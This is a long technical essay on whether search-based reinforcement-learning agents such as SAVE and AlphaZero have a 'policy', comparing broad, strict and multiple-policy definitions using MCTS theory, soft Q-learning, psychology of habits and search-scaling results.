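Researchers outside reinforcement learning use the word "policy" just as broadly. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than 15 research communities, including control engineering and operations research, that study sequential decisions under uncertainty. He defines policies as functions for making decisions given what is known at the time, and sorts them into four classes.

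| Class | How it chooses an action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy function approximation | Maps the state directly to an action | Charge a battery below one price and sell above another |
| Cost function approximation | Maximises an adjusted estimate of the payoff, with the adjustment tuned by trial | Add a bonus for options that are still uncertain |
| Value function approximation | Maximises the immediate payoff plus an estimate of future value | Take the action with the highest Q-value |
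| Direct lookahead | Plans ahead in an approximate model and carries out the first step | Plan a battery's charging from forecasts of wind and prices |

Powell calls Monte Carlo tree search "a classic direct lookahead". He also allows hybrids, such as a search over a limited number of steps that ends in a value estimate. An agent that searches over learned action values is a hybrid of this sort, and its tree policy is another policy inside the first. *The Information-Collecting Vehicle Routing Problem* (2023), which applies Powell's classes to emergency response after storms, uses the phrase "policy within the policy" for this arrangement and notes that designers often simplify the inner policy to save computation.

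Powell claims that his four classes cover every method anyone has proposed for such problems, and he supports this with a survey of the methods in use, not a proof. Even if the classification is incomplete, it is useful because it keeps a distinction that the broad definition might seem to lose, between an agent with a policy network and an agent that searches. Both have policies, but a stored policy is a policy function approximation. *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search*, a chapter of Powell's later book, distinguishes this class from the other three, which all have an optimisation problem inside the policy.

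A common definition also lets researchers compare methods by one measure, the expected total payoff of following each policy. Powell reports that in an energy storage problem, he and Stephan Meisel could make any of the four classes, or a hybrid, perform best by choosing the data. If only the first class counted as policies, they would have made the same comparison under another name.

### What an agent does and how it does it

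The broad definition separates an agent's behaviour from the process that produces it. Russell and Subramanian make this separation in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by distinguishing an agent function from an agent program. An agent function is an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. An agent program is software that implements such a mapping. It takes in one percept at a time, keeps an internal state and runs on a particular machine, which they call the architecture.

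Different programs can implement the same agent function. Someone could run a deterministic search in every position of a small game, record the moves in a table, and build a second program that looks them up. The two programs would make the same move in every position. They would differ in speed and memory use, and only the searching program would adapt if a programmer changed the rules in the simulator. On the broad view, they have the same policy until the rules change, because a policy depends only on what the agent does.

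There are also agent functions that no program can implement. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a perfectly rational agent, which at every instant takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. Choosing an action takes computation time, so no such agent can exist outside trivial environments. They therefore propose that designers look for the best program a given machine can run.

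### Visit counts as the solution to an optimisation problem

AlphaZero trains its network on visit shares, the proportions of simulations that go to each move. Its designers hand-wrote the rule that produces these shares. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) found that the shares approximate the solution to an optimization problem that researchers already used to train policies without search.

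Let q(a) be the search's current value for an action, P(a) the policy network's probability for it, and y any distribution over the actions. The solution is the y that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value the agent would get by drawing its action from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when y equals P and grows as they move apart. The problem is a regularised one, meaning that it includes a penalty for moving too far from a starting point, in this case the network's probabilities. With k actions and N simulations, the strength of the penalty is

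λ = c √N / (k + N)

so in a long search it falls roughly as 1/√N.

Suppose two actions have search values of 0.5 and 0.3, the network gives them equal probabilities, and c = 1. If the search values stay the same, the solution gives the better action a probability of 0.67 after 10 simulations, 0.81 after 100 and 0.93 after 1,000. The network has a large influence at first, but the search values gradually have more influence as the number of simulations grows.

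AlphaZero's search never computes this solution, but each simulation moves the visit shares towards it. Grill and colleagues prove that the selection rule always picks the action whose visit count has the steepest effect on the objective. They also prove that the chosen action's share is never above its share in the solution, where they count one extra visit for each action to avoid dividing by zero. The search therefore keeps giving simulations to actions that have had too few. If the solution stayed fixed, the largest gap between any action's visit share and its share in the solution would be at most

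(k − 1) / (k + N)

For eight actions, that is about 0.12 after 50 simulations and less than 0.01 after 800. In a real search, the values change as results come in, so the solution changes too, and the visit shares only approximate it.

Grill and colleagues prove a similar result for a slightly modified version of UCT, using a different measure of distance instead of KL. When there is no policy network, they use equal probabilities for all actions. Their analysis therefore extends to how searches like SAVE's distribute their simulations, but not to how SAVE makes its final choice of action.

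Grill and colleagues also used the result to improve a scaled-down version of MuZero, computing the solution directly and using it in place of the visit shares. In Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, the modified agent learned faster and reached clearly higher scores. The advantage shrank as the number of simulations grew, and from about 24 per move the two agents performed similarly. The same pattern appeared in a simulated running task with about 30 effective actions.

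Visit shares are a poor summary of a short search. With five simulations, they can take only a few values, and a promising discovery on the last simulation barely changes them. Grill and colleagues designed their method for cases like the tests Hamrick and colleagues ran with few simulations.

Someone who thinks that only a stored rule is a policy could answer that the search was helping to train one. This is largely right at five simulations, where most of the improvement came from giving the network a better training target. At 50 simulations, most of it came from using the solution inside the search to choose which branches to explore. The mathematics of policy optimisation applied there too, although the probabilities are calculated afresh at each node.

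### Randomness, memory and time limits

An agent may choose different actions after different searches from the same state, because the search samples random outcomes or because the agent sometimes explores. On the broad view, the agent then has a stochastic policy, where π(a|s) is the long-run proportion of searches from s after which the agent chooses a. Kearns and colleagues' definition of a policy allows for this, since their own planner is random.

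A search-based policy still differs in practice from a policy network, which outputs its probabilities directly. Estimating the probabilities of a search-based policy usually requires running the search many times. If 70 runs out of 100 choose left, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79. REINFORCE uses the gradient of the logarithm of this probability, so it is harder to apply to a search than to a network.

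Memory is harder to fit into this view. A program that keeps part of its tree between moves may reach the same position by two routes with different simulations already done. It may then choose differently, even if it runs the same number of new simulations. In the worked example, a single extra simulation was enough to change the choice. Kearns and colleagues require a policy to depend only on the current state. Their planner meets this condition because it starts a new tree for each choice, but a program that reuses its tree does not.

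One reply is to let the policy depend on the agent's history, as Russell and Subramanian's agent functions do, and another is to treat the leftover tree as part of the state. Sutton and Barto encourage readers to think of the state as whatever information the agent has about its environment, though a half-finished calculation fits that description less well than an observation does. Both replies work, but under either one the value of the agent's policy in a position is no longer a single number, because it also depends on the tree the agent brought with it.

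Time limits raise a similar problem. A program that searches for one second completes more simulations on a faster computer and may play a different move. The move may also change if another program is using the processor. The program's code alone therefore doesn't determine its policy. Russell and Subramanian's framework handles this by specifying the machine as well as the program, which together implement an agent function. Unpredictable delays can count as another source of randomness. Limiting the number of simulations instead of the time avoids most of the difficulty, since the same search then gives the same result on slow and fast machines.

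The agent function also assigns an output to each time step the agent spends thinking, and that output can be a null action. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In a timed game, its policy would be to do nothing, and it would lose.

### A policy that changes with every update

A learning agent changes its action values as it trains, so it may not follow any one rule for long. Sutton and Barto's definition allows for this with the words "at a given time". Each setting of the network's weights gives a policy, so training produces a sequence of policies.

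The greedy policy changes surprisingly fast during learning. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two Q-learning agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. On average, a single network update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states taken from the replay buffer for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. They also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000.

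At this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in an average state. Much of this change is not improvement, since the action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when scores had levelled off. Most of the switches were between actions with different effects. The action changed less often when the training method widened the gaps between action values, and much less often when only a linear function was left to train in place of the deep network.

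Churn also affects what an agent experiences. In many games, DoubleDQN learned well even when ε-greedy exploration stopped after a short initial phase, because its changing greedy policy led it to try a variety of actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed random exploration and also made the agent act from a copy of the network updated only every 120,000 frames, performance often collapsed.

These findings make it misleading to speak of "the policy" of an agent in training without saying when. They are still consistent with the broad definition, because measuring churn means comparing the policy before an update with the policy after it. Churn also occurs in agents with a policy network. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, found unintended changes in the outputs of both policy and value networks for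 states outside the current training batch. They argue that each kind of churn adds to the other and biases learning. Schaul and colleagues measured greedy choices without search, so their percentages may not hold for a search-based policy. Search could correct some of the changes if it finds real rewards, but it could pass them on if it relies on the changing values at its leaves.

### Whether the definition is trivial

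If any mapping from situations to actions is a policy, then everything that acts has one. A thermostat has a policy of switching on the heating below a certain temperature. Even a rock could have one, if doing nothing counts as an action. The claim that a search agent has a policy would then be true but uninformative.

The definition excludes some things that people might call a policy. A table of action values is not a policy until someone adds a rule for choosing from it, and the same is true of a simulator. A search procedure with no stopping rule is not a policy either, because it does not give an action.

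The concept of a policy is useful even though every complete agent has one on this view. Every physical object has mass, and people still weigh objects to find out how much. Researchers likewise ask how much reward an agent's policy earns, how much computation it needs and how it changes during training, and rarely whether the agent has one. The sparse-sampling theorem gives a non-obvious answer to a question of this kind. A full table of moves for backgammon would be too large to write out, but a planner can represent a near-optimal policy for a problem of any size with a short program and a simulator, if it has enough time for each move.

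The charge is stronger when the question is about how the agent works internally. A programmer may want to know whether the agent has a component that can be copied into another system, or one that outputs the probability of each action without running a search. Knowing that the agent has a policy in the broad sense does not help, because every agent has one. The programmer would need to know which of Powell's classes the policy belongs to, or examine the agent program itself.

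## The view that a policy must be learned and stored

Many researchers use the word "policy" in a stricter sense, for the component that this programmer is looking for: a function from situations to actions that the agent has learned and keeps in a network's weights or a table. A SAVE agent has a simulator, a search procedure and learned values. Together these produce a pattern in its moves, but on this view the pattern is not a policy, because the agent doesn't store it as a separate component.

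The stricter sense has clear advantages. REINFORCE improves a policy by changing the parameters θ, so we can identify what training has changed. An engineer can load those parameters onto another machine, even one without a simulator, and expect the same action probabilities. The stricter sense also makes it informative to say that something has a policy, because rocks and thermostats don't have one.

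The requirement that a policy be stored matters more than the requirement that it be learned. A table of chess openings that a grandmaster typed in by hand works just like a learned table, so it would be odd to call only one of them a policy.

### Sorting agents by what they learn

Teachers often classify agents by what they learn. David Silver divides them into three groups in *Lecture 1* of his introductory course at University College London. Policy-based agents have a policy and no value function, actor-critic agents have both, and value-based agents have a value function and "No Policy (Implicit)". A SAVE agent learns only action values, so it is value-based in this classification.

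The word in brackets is ambiguous. It could mean that a value-based agent has no policy, or that it has one that isn't stored separately. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a set of slides from McGill University, describes value-based agents more mildly, as learning values and having an "implicit policy", such as ε-greedy. Silver uses "policy" in two senses. He lists the policy among the components that an agent may or may not include, which fits the strict view. He also defines a policy as the agent's behaviour, which every agent has.

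Sutton and Barto draw a similar contrast when they write that the policies of value-based methods would not exist without the value estimates, but they still call them policies.

These classifications show that practitioners need a name for the learned component and often call it the policy. They are weaker evidence about search, because they sort agents by what they learn rather than how they decide. Silver's scheme treats having a model as a separate question, so a Q-learning agent that takes the highest value and a SAVE agent that runs ten simulations are both value-based. If being value-based means that SAVE lacks a policy, the simplest Q-learning agent lacks one too.

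### Habits and goal-directed choice

Psychology offers a better argument. An animal acts from habit when a stimulus triggers a learned response more or less automatically. Its action is goal-directed when it depends on the outcome the animal expects and how much the animal wants that outcome. Sutton and Barto compare a policy to what psychologists would call a set of stimulus–response rules. Such rules describe habits, but Sutton and Barto also allow policies that involve search.

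In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published an experiment that can show which kind of control an animal is using. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then they removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely and injected some of them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After a few sessions, the injected rats refused the pellets. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, and these rats pressed it less than the others from the start. They had never felt ill after pressing the lever, so a stored link between the lever and pressing could not explain the change. They seemed to have combined their knowledge that pressing brought pellets and that pellets were now bad, though not every psychologist accepts this explanation.

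Adams repeated the procedure in 1982 with different amounts of training. The injections greatly reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but had little effect in rats that had made 500. Extended practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Daw, Niv and Dayan modelled the distinction computationally in 2005. According to the summary in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, their theory has a "tree" system, which builds a model of the task and uses it to find the best sequence of steps, and a "cache" system, which stores only which action in each situation is expected to bring the higher reward. The cache needs less computation but adapts less well when the environment changes. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, modelled how an animal might switch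 between habit and deliberation by weighing the accuracy gained from searching against the time it takes.

The rat experiment has a counterpart for a search agent. In the earlier worked example, the learned values favoured left by 0.6 to 0.5. After three simulations the search also chose left, because it found that the most promising action in state y gave a reward of only 0.1. Suppose a programmer raises that reward to 0.9 in both the game and the simulator, and leaves the network alone. The third simulation now returns 0.9, the average for right becomes (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.73, and the agent goes right at once. A greedy agent, which takes the action with the highest learned value, would keep going left until further training corrected the network. By this test the searching agent is goal-directed and the greedy agent has a habit, so if a policy is a set of habits, only the greedy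 agent has one.

However, the result depends on the search budget. With two simulations, the search never reaches the changed reward, so the agent makes the same choice before and after the change. A SAVE agent relies on values from earlier training past the edge of its search tree, so it is as insensitive to a change there as the overtrained rats were.

The psychological theory also fits the strict view imperfectly, because the cache holds values and not responses. *Investigating habits*, a review of the research, likewise describes the habit-like system as storing value from experience, and reports vigorous debate about such models. The part of a SAVE agent most like a habit is therefore its action-value network. Under Silver's classification, an agent with only that network has no policy, or at most an implicit one. The distinction between habits and plans does not match the one between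 policies and values, so the two arguments do not support the same version of the strict view.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, an essay Beren Millidge wrote at the AI company Conjecture, makes the same division as the psychologists. A direct optimiser works out a response to each situation as it arises, as MCTS does when it builds a tree for a single move. An amortised optimiser learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it to new cases with little computation, so the computation spent on learning is spread over many later uses.

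A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing time, whereas one that relies on a learned mapping would have to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best solution, but the amortised optimiser would still find only the best estimate its training data support. Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computation can diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour, while an amortised one is likely to stay closer to what it has learned.

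The best reason to reserve "policy" for a learned mapping may be that knowing an agent has a policy would then help people predict how it is likely to behave in new circumstances, which it doesn't under the broad definition. These predictions could still be wrong, because a network can generalise badly to situations unlike those in its training.

However, Millidge counts Q-learning as amortised, along with policy gradients. Under his distinction, a SAVE agent's network is therefore amortised and its search is direct. He describes AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a hybrid of this kind. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the two types are better understood as ends of a spectrum than as separate categories.

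A SAVE agent can move along that spectrum because its budget can be 0, 10 or 50 simulations per decision. No number above zero is an obvious point at which it stops having a policy. A fully trained SAVE agent usually performs almost as well without search at test time, so if a strict definition put the boundary at the first simulation, the agent would lose its policy while barely changing what it does.

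A narrower definition of amortisation better supports the strict view. The *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* defines amortised methods as those that learn to predict the solutions to recurring, similar problems. A policy network fits this definition because it outputs a solution, either an action or a distribution over actions. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piche and colleagues, 2021) describes policy networks trained with an entropy or KL term in this way, and adds that such direct mappings can give suboptimal results.

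An action-value network predicts how good each candidate action is, but the agent must still find the best one. With two actions, this takes a single comparison. When an action consists of seven continuous numbers, as for the robot arm described earlier, it requires solving an optimisation problem. On this definition, a Q-function falls short of a stored policy by the computation needed to find the best action, which may be almost nothing or a great deal.

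### The chess program that brought its queen out early

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no such rule. The tendency emerged from how it processed positions and moves.

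A search agent raises the same puzzle. An observer may be able to predict its choices from a regular pattern, but the agent may not have that pattern in the way it has its learned values. Jerry Fodor discussed Dennett's example in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and asked whether the program consults the rule as it operates. It doesn't consult the queen rule, but it does consult its representations of the board. By that test, a SAVE agent has its action values and its simulator, because it uses both in every search. Its search-based policy describes what it does, but the agent never consults that policy.

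The cause of a pattern in a program's play affects whether the pattern will continue when conditions change. If a chess program brings its queen out because its opening book contains those moves, it will still do so on a faster computer. If it does so because its search stops too early to find the attacks on the queen, a faster computer may remove the tendency by allowing a deeper search. Someone who knows only the pattern cannot tell which will happen.

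However, a policy network that tends to bring its queen out early need not contain that rule either. Its weights determine a probability for every move in a given position, and a general tendency can emerge from them just as it can from a search. Defenders of the strict view therefore cannot require a policy to be a rule written explicitly in the agent, and they need another account of how a network can contain a policy.

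David Kirsh's *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) argues that explicitness has more to do with how quickly a system can get at information and use it than with whether the information is simply there, like words on a page, as people often think. The expression "the cube root of 125" determines the number 5, but a reader has to do some work to obtain it. A telephone directory contains the name that goes with every number, but its order makes it easy only to find a number from a name.

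On this account, a policy network represents its policy explicitly because one pass through the network gives the action probabilities. A short list of action values is almost as easy to use. The sparse-sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues is at the other extreme, since it may need an enormous number of simulator calls to produce one action. A SAVE agent with ten simulations falls in between. Kirsh's account explains why engineers value a policy network, but because it treats explicitness as a matter of degree, it doesn't identify a point at which an agent begins to have a policy.

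### Towell's agent without habits

Alex Towell takes a related view in *The Policy*, an essay about his novel of the same name. In the novel, an AI called SIGMA learns a Q-function and searches through possible futures before every output. A character explains the title: "The Policy isn't what SIGMA has learned. The Policy is how SIGMA decides." An earlier post about the novel, *The Policy* (2024), makes the same contrast between a process and an artifact.

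Towell agrees with the strict view that SIGMA has no cached function from states to actions. But he departs from that view by calling the search process the policy, which brings him close to Sutton and Barto's broad definition. He also claims that SIGMA has no habits, reflexes or cached responses of any kind. He writes that nobody can make it unlearn a problematic behaviour, because it has cached nothing to unlearn.

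That claim is wrong because the Q-function is itself a cache. It summarises what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions, and the agent reuses it at every decision. The agent could choose before searching by taking the action with the highest value. More training can change the values and therefore the results of later searches, so the agent can unlearn a behaviour that depends on them.

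The stored values also determine much of what SIGMA searches. In the essay, SIGMA uses them to discard 95% of branches when it is uncertain and up to 99.9% when it is confident. It has also learned how much to prune, so it has a learned rule for how much to search. Towell partly concedes this when he writes that a sufficiently good Q-function "converges toward a cached policy anyway".

His description still partly fits agents whose learned values are poor, such as the one Hamrick and colleagues trained without the amortisation loss. Nobody could have inferred that agent's good behaviour from its network. But even that agent started each search from cached values.

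### Action values as a stored policy

An action-value network may itself be a stored policy if its values are enough to choose actions. A soft-max of those values gives a probability for each action, as a policy network does.

The soft-max is more than a convenient way to turn values into probabilities. Suppose an agent in some state wants a high expected value but also wants to keep its choices varied. It can look for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

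Σ π(a) Q(a) + t H(π)

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The temperature t is a positive number that sets how much variety is worth. Now define

V = t ln Σ exp( Q(b) / t )

p(a) = exp( (Q(a) − V) / t )

Subtracting V makes the probabilities p(a) add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = V + t ln p(a), and putting this into the first expression turns it into

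V − t Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / p(a) )

The sum is the KL divergence between π and p, which is positive unless the two are equal. The best policy is therefore p, the softmax of the action values, and V is the highest score the agent can reach. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives a more general form of this argument, which replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

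For the learned values of 0.6 and 0.5 at t = 1, the exponentials are about 1.822 and 1.649. Dividing each by their sum, 3.471, gives the earlier probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475. Lower temperatures favour the better action more strongly:

| Temperature t | V | Probability of left (value 0.6) | Probability of right (value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.244 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.631 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
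| 0.01 | 0.600 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |

At t = 1, V is higher than both action values because it includes the bonus for variety. As t approaches zero, V approaches the highest action value and the soft-max approaches the greedy policy. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) identifies standard Q-learning as this zero-temperature limit. SAVE's amortisation loss compares two soft-maxes of this kind, so SAVE already uses its action values as a policy during training.

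The connection extends to how agents learn. Soft Q-learning is a version of Q-learning that includes the bonus for variety in the return and uses V in place of the maximum. Consider a problem with a single state, in which the agent takes action a and receives reward r. If Q(a) is written as V + t ln p(a), the squared error becomes

½ ( V + t ln p(a) − r )²

The gradient of this error contains the term −t r ∇ ln p(a). Training moves against the gradient, so this term produces the REINFORCE update multiplied by t. Schulman and colleagues show that the whole gradient, averaged over the agent's actions, consists of a policy-gradient part and a part that corrects V. So an agent that appears to learn only action values makes the same update as an actor-critic agent.

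The proof applies only if the return includes the entropy or KL term and the agent draws its actions from the soft-max policy. The two updates are equal on average but can differ on individual samples. The equivalence also gives the error in V a weight of 1/t relative to the policy gradient, where t is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01 that weight is 100. Schulman and colleagues' standard actor-critic agent used 0.5, and both the actor-critic and Q-learning methods were unstable at 100. With the weights adjusted to match, their Q-learning agent learned Atari games in much the same way as the actor-critic agent. SAVE uses the ordinary maximum and learns from actions its search selected, so the proof doesn't show that SAVE is a policy-gradient method, although the soft-max of its learned values is still a policy.

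Turning values into a policy loses information. A soft-max keeps only the differences between values, so the policy cannot show how good the state is. In the worked example, state s has learned values of 0.6 and 0.5 and state x has 0.4 and 0.3. The soft-max gives probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475 in both states, although the agent expects more reward from s. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) makes the same point about learning, where the policy gradient alone cannot determine a constant added to every action value in a state. The probabilities also do not reveal the size of the gaps between values unless the temperature is known, since values of 6 and 5 at t = 10 give the same probabilities.

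A search agent compares left with right using the best learned values in the states its simulations reach, 0.4 in x and 0.8 in y. Soft-max probabilities would show which action to prefer in each state but not which state is better, and the agent needs that information for the comparison. AlphaZero's network provides it through a separate value output.

An action-value network therefore contains all the information in the soft-max policy, and more. The extra information would be a strange reason to deny that the agent has stored a policy.

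One argument for the strict view is that action values do not determine a temperature, or even whether to use a soft-max, so a single Q-function is compatible with many policies. Policy networks differ from this less than it may seem, because a programmer can also change their temperature or always take the most probable action. Training gives a better reason to distinguish action values from a policy. Sutton and Barto point out that action values converge to particular numbers, so a soft-max over them at a fixed temperature may never settle on one action. If two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the temperature is 1, the worse action keeps a probability of 0.475 however long training lasts. A policy-gradient agent without an entropy bonus could reduce that probability almost to zero.

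Drawing an action from the soft-max can also be hard. With continuous actions, the sum in V becomes an integral over every possible action, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* notes that sampling from the implicit policy then requires approximate inference. The stored values determine the policy, but the agent still needs substantial computation to use it.

For a SAVE agent, a defender of the strict view can answer most strongly that the agent does not choose its moves from the soft-max of its learned values. It acts on the values produced by the search, which can favour a different action. The defender can therefore still say that the rule behind the agent's moves is not stored anywhere, but must give up the claim that the agent has no stored policy at all.

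## The view that such an agent has several policies

A SAVE agent has two rules for choosing actions, one given by its stored values and one, produced by search, that its moves follow. Both are policies in the mathematical sense. On the third view, neither is "the" policy, and we can't say what the agent's policy is until we know which rule the questioner means. That depends on whether they want to predict the agent's next move, which the search determines, or to know what training has stored in the values.

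### Five candidates

Researchers already need separate names for at least five rules in an agent of this kind.

| Policy | How it picks an action | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | Takes the highest learned value, without search | Valuing new states in the tree, and acting when search is off |
| Tree policy | Adds an exploration bonus to each search value and takes the highest total | Choosing which branch to simulate next |
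| Search-based policy | Runs a set number of simulations and compares the results at the root | Choosing real actions |
| Behaviour policy | Follows the search-based policy but sometimes acts at random | Gathering experience during training |
| Target policy | Takes whatever action the learning rule assumes will come next | Fixing which values the network learns |

In the earlier worked example, the greedy and search-based policies chose different actions with two simulations and the same action with three, so even "the search-based policy" refers to a family of policies, one for each number of simulations.

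The tree policy differs from both by design. Its exploration bonus sometimes makes it choose doubtful moves, which is sensible in a simulator but would be reckless in a real game.

The behaviour policy depends on whether the agent is training. With four actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent takes an action other than its preferred one 7.5% of the time. AlphaZero also chooses its final move by different rules in training and in matches, so it has two ways of acting with the same network and search.

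In Q-learning, the target policy and the greedy policy are the same rule, although the churn described earlier can leave the values out of date for the current greedy policy. In agents with a policy network, the target policy is often that network, and the agent may act differently from it.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the agent had learned the optimal action values. Its greedy policy would then choose the same actions as an exhaustive search in a perfect model, except perhaps where two actions tied, and only the rules that explore would still differ. Real agents have several distinct policies mostly because their action values are approximate and their searches are short.

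### Several choices from one finished tree

Fixing the network, the simulator and the budget still doesn't settle the policy, because a program can read a finished tree in more than one way. Suppose a search of 100 simulations ends with these results for three moves:

| Rule | Move A (60 visits, average 0.52) | Move B (30 visits, average 0.50) | Move C (10 visits, average 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
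| Most visits | Always | Never | Never |
| In proportion to visits | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest average | Never | Never | Always |
| Soft-max of averages, temperature 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Soft-max of averages, temperature 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Such a tree could arise if the search had only recently found a strong continuation after C. A program that plays the most-visited move picks A, one that plays the highest average picks C, and one that samples from a softmax at temperature 1 chooses almost at random.

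*General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero* (Jaldevik, 2024, master's thesis, Delft University of Technology) separates building a search tree from choosing an action with it. Visit counts are informative only because the tree policy sends more simulations to actions that look good. A breadth-first search, which explores all branches at one depth before going deeper, gives a uniform distribution of visits. A program that sampled moves in proportion to those visits would play at random, whatever the search had revealed about their values. Less extreme changes to the tree policy, such as a badly chosen exploration constant, can also make visit counts a poor guide.

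Each rule also implies a different value for the root state. In the example, an agent that chose in proportion to visits would expect 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.517, while one that took the highest average would expect 0.55. Jaldevik treats these as two estimates of the best achievable value. The visit-weighted figure tends to be too low because it includes poor actions that the search tried. The highest average depends on a single action, and may come from only a few noisy simulations.

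His formulas show that weighting by visits produces the least noisy average when there is no discounting and the simulation results are independent and equally noisy, because it gives every result the same weight. Without those conditions, a different rule may do better. Jaldevik proposed several that balance expected value against variance. In two small grid tasks, Cliff Walking and Frozen Lake, they helped most when the search budget was small. With a large budget, the choice of rule matters less because the most-visited action is usually the highest-valued one.

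The agent's policy also depends on the rules used inside the search. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several such rules in chess and 9×9 Go, using the same trained networks in every program. One new rule, paired with a particular estimate of the action values, was the strongest at every search budget in both games. Without that pairing, its advantage over an older rule disappeared at budgets of 8 and 24 simulations. The same networks therefore support policies of different quality, even when the search budget is the same.

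### How far the policies differ in strength

The distinction between policies matters because some can play much better than others. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program that preceded AlphaZero, is an example. Like AlphaZero, it could play straight from its network's move probabilities, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as running 1,600 simulations before each move. Its training depended on a gap between these two ways of playing. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains that AlphaZero's network is stronger with search than without it, so games played with search give the network something better to learn from.

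Jones measured the effect of search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training and played the snapshots against one another to rate them on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. He then varied only the size of the search tree, from one node to 512, for a selection of the 9×9 snapshots. Each snapshot's rating rose along an S-shaped curve, with larger trees helping a great deal over part of the range and much less near the ends.

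He also found that training could substitute for search. With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search compute, until its search tree had only a single node. If that rate held throughout and search compute was proportional to the number of nodes, replacing a 512-node search with a single-node one would take about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. On reflection, he suggested that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet.

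These results date from 2021 and cover only small networks and one game with simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. It credits the trade-off between training and search to Jones alone, so that part of his result has narrower support.

An equal rating does not mean an equal policy. A lightly trained agent with a large tree and a heavily trained agent with a small one may win equally often while choosing different moves. A 2026 experiment in chess measured both strength and agreement. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took one network, froze its weights and varied only the number of visits in its search. Against the same opponent, its score rose as follows:

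| Visits per move | Score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.318 |
| 400 | 0.537 |
| 600 | 0.580 |
| 1,000 | 0.662 |
| 1,600 | 0.748 |

Over the middle and upper part of this range, each doubling of the visits added about 81 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 61%. The individual steps were noisy, so the overall trend is more reliable than any one of them. With 600 visits, the program picked the same best move as its own 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions, even though both searches used the same network weights. Some of the disagreements may have been between moves of almost equal value, so the figure shows how often the policies differ but not how much the difference affects the strength of play.

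Comparing the policies on a fixed set of positions also misses part of the difference between them, because each policy leads to different positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) makes this point about a strong chess network trained to reproduce the visit counts of a search. Its training games were played with search. When the network plays without search, it makes weaker moves and so reaches positions that are less common in those games.

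The same comparison is possible in robotics, where actions are continuous and a planner usually replaces the tree. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) describes LOOP, a method that looks a fixed number of steps ahead in a learned model and uses a learned value for everything beyond. In some tests the agents learned from a fixed body of recorded data, so planning could affect only how they acted afterwards. Adding lookahead improved the average score by 15.91% over one learning algorithm and 29.49% over another. The gains varied widely. The score rose from 65.73 to 85.83 on one dataset for a hopping robot, but only from 41.14 to 41.54 on the matching dataset for a running robot.

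### Which policy the values describe

Search also raises a problem for learning, because every action value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. If search chooses the agent's actions but the values are for a different policy, they can be perfectly accurate for that policy and still badly wrong for the agent's actual behavior.

SAVE's Q-learning loss has this property, because it trains the values of the greedy policy while the agent acts by search, though the amortisation loss narrows the gap. The mismatch is smaller in AlphaZero, whose value estimate is trained on the results of games played using search. The estimate still reflects the exploratory moves made in training and the weaker networks used in earlier games.

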